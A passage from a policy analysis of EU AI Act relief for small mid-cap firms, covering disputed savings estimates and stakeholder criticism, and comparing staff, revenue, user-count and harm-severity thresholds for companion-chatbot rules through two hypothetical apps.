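Even that total looks too high, apparently because the Commission left out its own assumption that 41% of small mid-caps use AI. It started with 38,000 of these firms and also assumed that a third of those using AI develop it, and that a tenth of the developers make high-risk systems. Multiplying all of these gives about 520 firms and a saving of roughly €1 million.

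Eunews reported a much larger saving, at least €225 million a year, from simplifications for SMEs and small mid-caps. In the Commission's working document, €222.75 million comes from dropping firms' duty to train staff in AI, a change that would have helped companies of every size. The final law softened that duty instead of abolishing it.

A better argument for including small mid-caps is that duties shouldn't jump when a growing firm hires its 250th employee. The Commission called this jump a "cliff-edge effect", according to PPC Land (2026). The extension doesn't remove the jump, but moves it to a size at which firms can more easily afford a compliance team.

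### What ACT wanted, and what critics say

ACT successfully pushed for small mid-caps to get the same flexibility as SMEs. It also welcomed the later deadlines, the greater freedom to test products in real-world conditions, and the softer training duty.

It didn't get the practical tools and templates it wanted, or any relief from the rules on general-purpose models. It also complains that there are too few outside assessors and that a later deadline doesn't make compliance cheaper. The last point is fair, although some costs should fall as standards appear.

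The Jacques Delors Centre calls the wider package's savings estimates simplistic and one-sided, and thinks several of its amendments could create loopholes and legal uncertainty. The Commission's calculations for small mid-caps support the criticism of the estimates. But the relief for small firms is a minor part of the package, and delaying the high-risk duties for all firms probably matters more to users.

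### Four ways to draw the line

A law can base lighter duties on a company's size, measured by staff, revenue or users, or on how badly its product could hurt someone. The table applies one version of each test to the two apps, assuming that both admit children. The limit of one million users is hypothetical.

| Test for lighter duties | Natter: 5 staff, 20,000 users | Murmur: 30 staff, 20 million users |
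|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 250 staff | Lighter | Lighter |
| Revenue under $500 million a year | Lighter | Lighter |
| Fewer than one million weekly users | Lighter | Full |
| No serious risk to life or health | Full | Full |

Headcount is easy to check and partly reflects a firm's capacity to do the paperwork, but it is almost no guide to how many people a chatbot could harm. A firm can also keep its headcount low by using contractors. The EU applies financial limits as well as staff limits, but Murmur would still count as an SME with a turnover of €20 million.

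Revenue is a better guide to what a firm can afford, and California uses it to decide which firms need the child safety audits in Adam's Law. Murmur would have to earn $25 a year from every user to reach the $500 million threshold. An app that is free while it grows could therefore have a very large audience for years without an audit.

That audit rule is the clearest size threshold in the US companion-chatbot laws. The rest of Adam's Law, including the default settings and the risk assessment, applies to operators of any size that admit children. California's SB 243 and New York's 2025 law have no size threshold for their crisis protocols. The exemptions in New York's newer Act depend on the chatbot's purpose.

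The number of users is the best of these measures for predicting total harm. It is harder to verify because one person may have several accounts, and an app that suddenly becomes popular can pass the limit within days. A limit as high as the one in the EU's Digital Services Act, which reserves its strictest duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, would leave Murmur out.

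Severity of harm is the only test that fully answers the objection about the harmed user. *Digital Omnibus*, by the EU advisory committee EESC, supports matching duties to actual risk and simplifying the rules for small firms. But somebody has to judge what counts as severe, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include companion apps. A test based only on severity would also treat an app with 20,000 users the same as one with 20 million.

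A law could use different criteria for different duties. The severity of the possible harm would determine which safeguards are compulsory, so both apps would need a working, tested crisis protocol. The number of users would determine how much evidence the firm must provide. Natter might run a few hundred tests and keep a short risk register, while Murmur would need far more tests and an outside audit. Staff size and revenue would affect only the fees, the length of the forms and the time allowed to comply.

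Governments can also make the same duties cheaper to meet. SME representatives told Renda and colleagues that they wanted shared systems for testing and legal advice. In Intellera's model, public support cut the cost of compliance by about €72,000. A free set of crisis tests, written with clinicians and updated regularly, would probably save Natter more than a shorter form would, and its users would keep the same protection.
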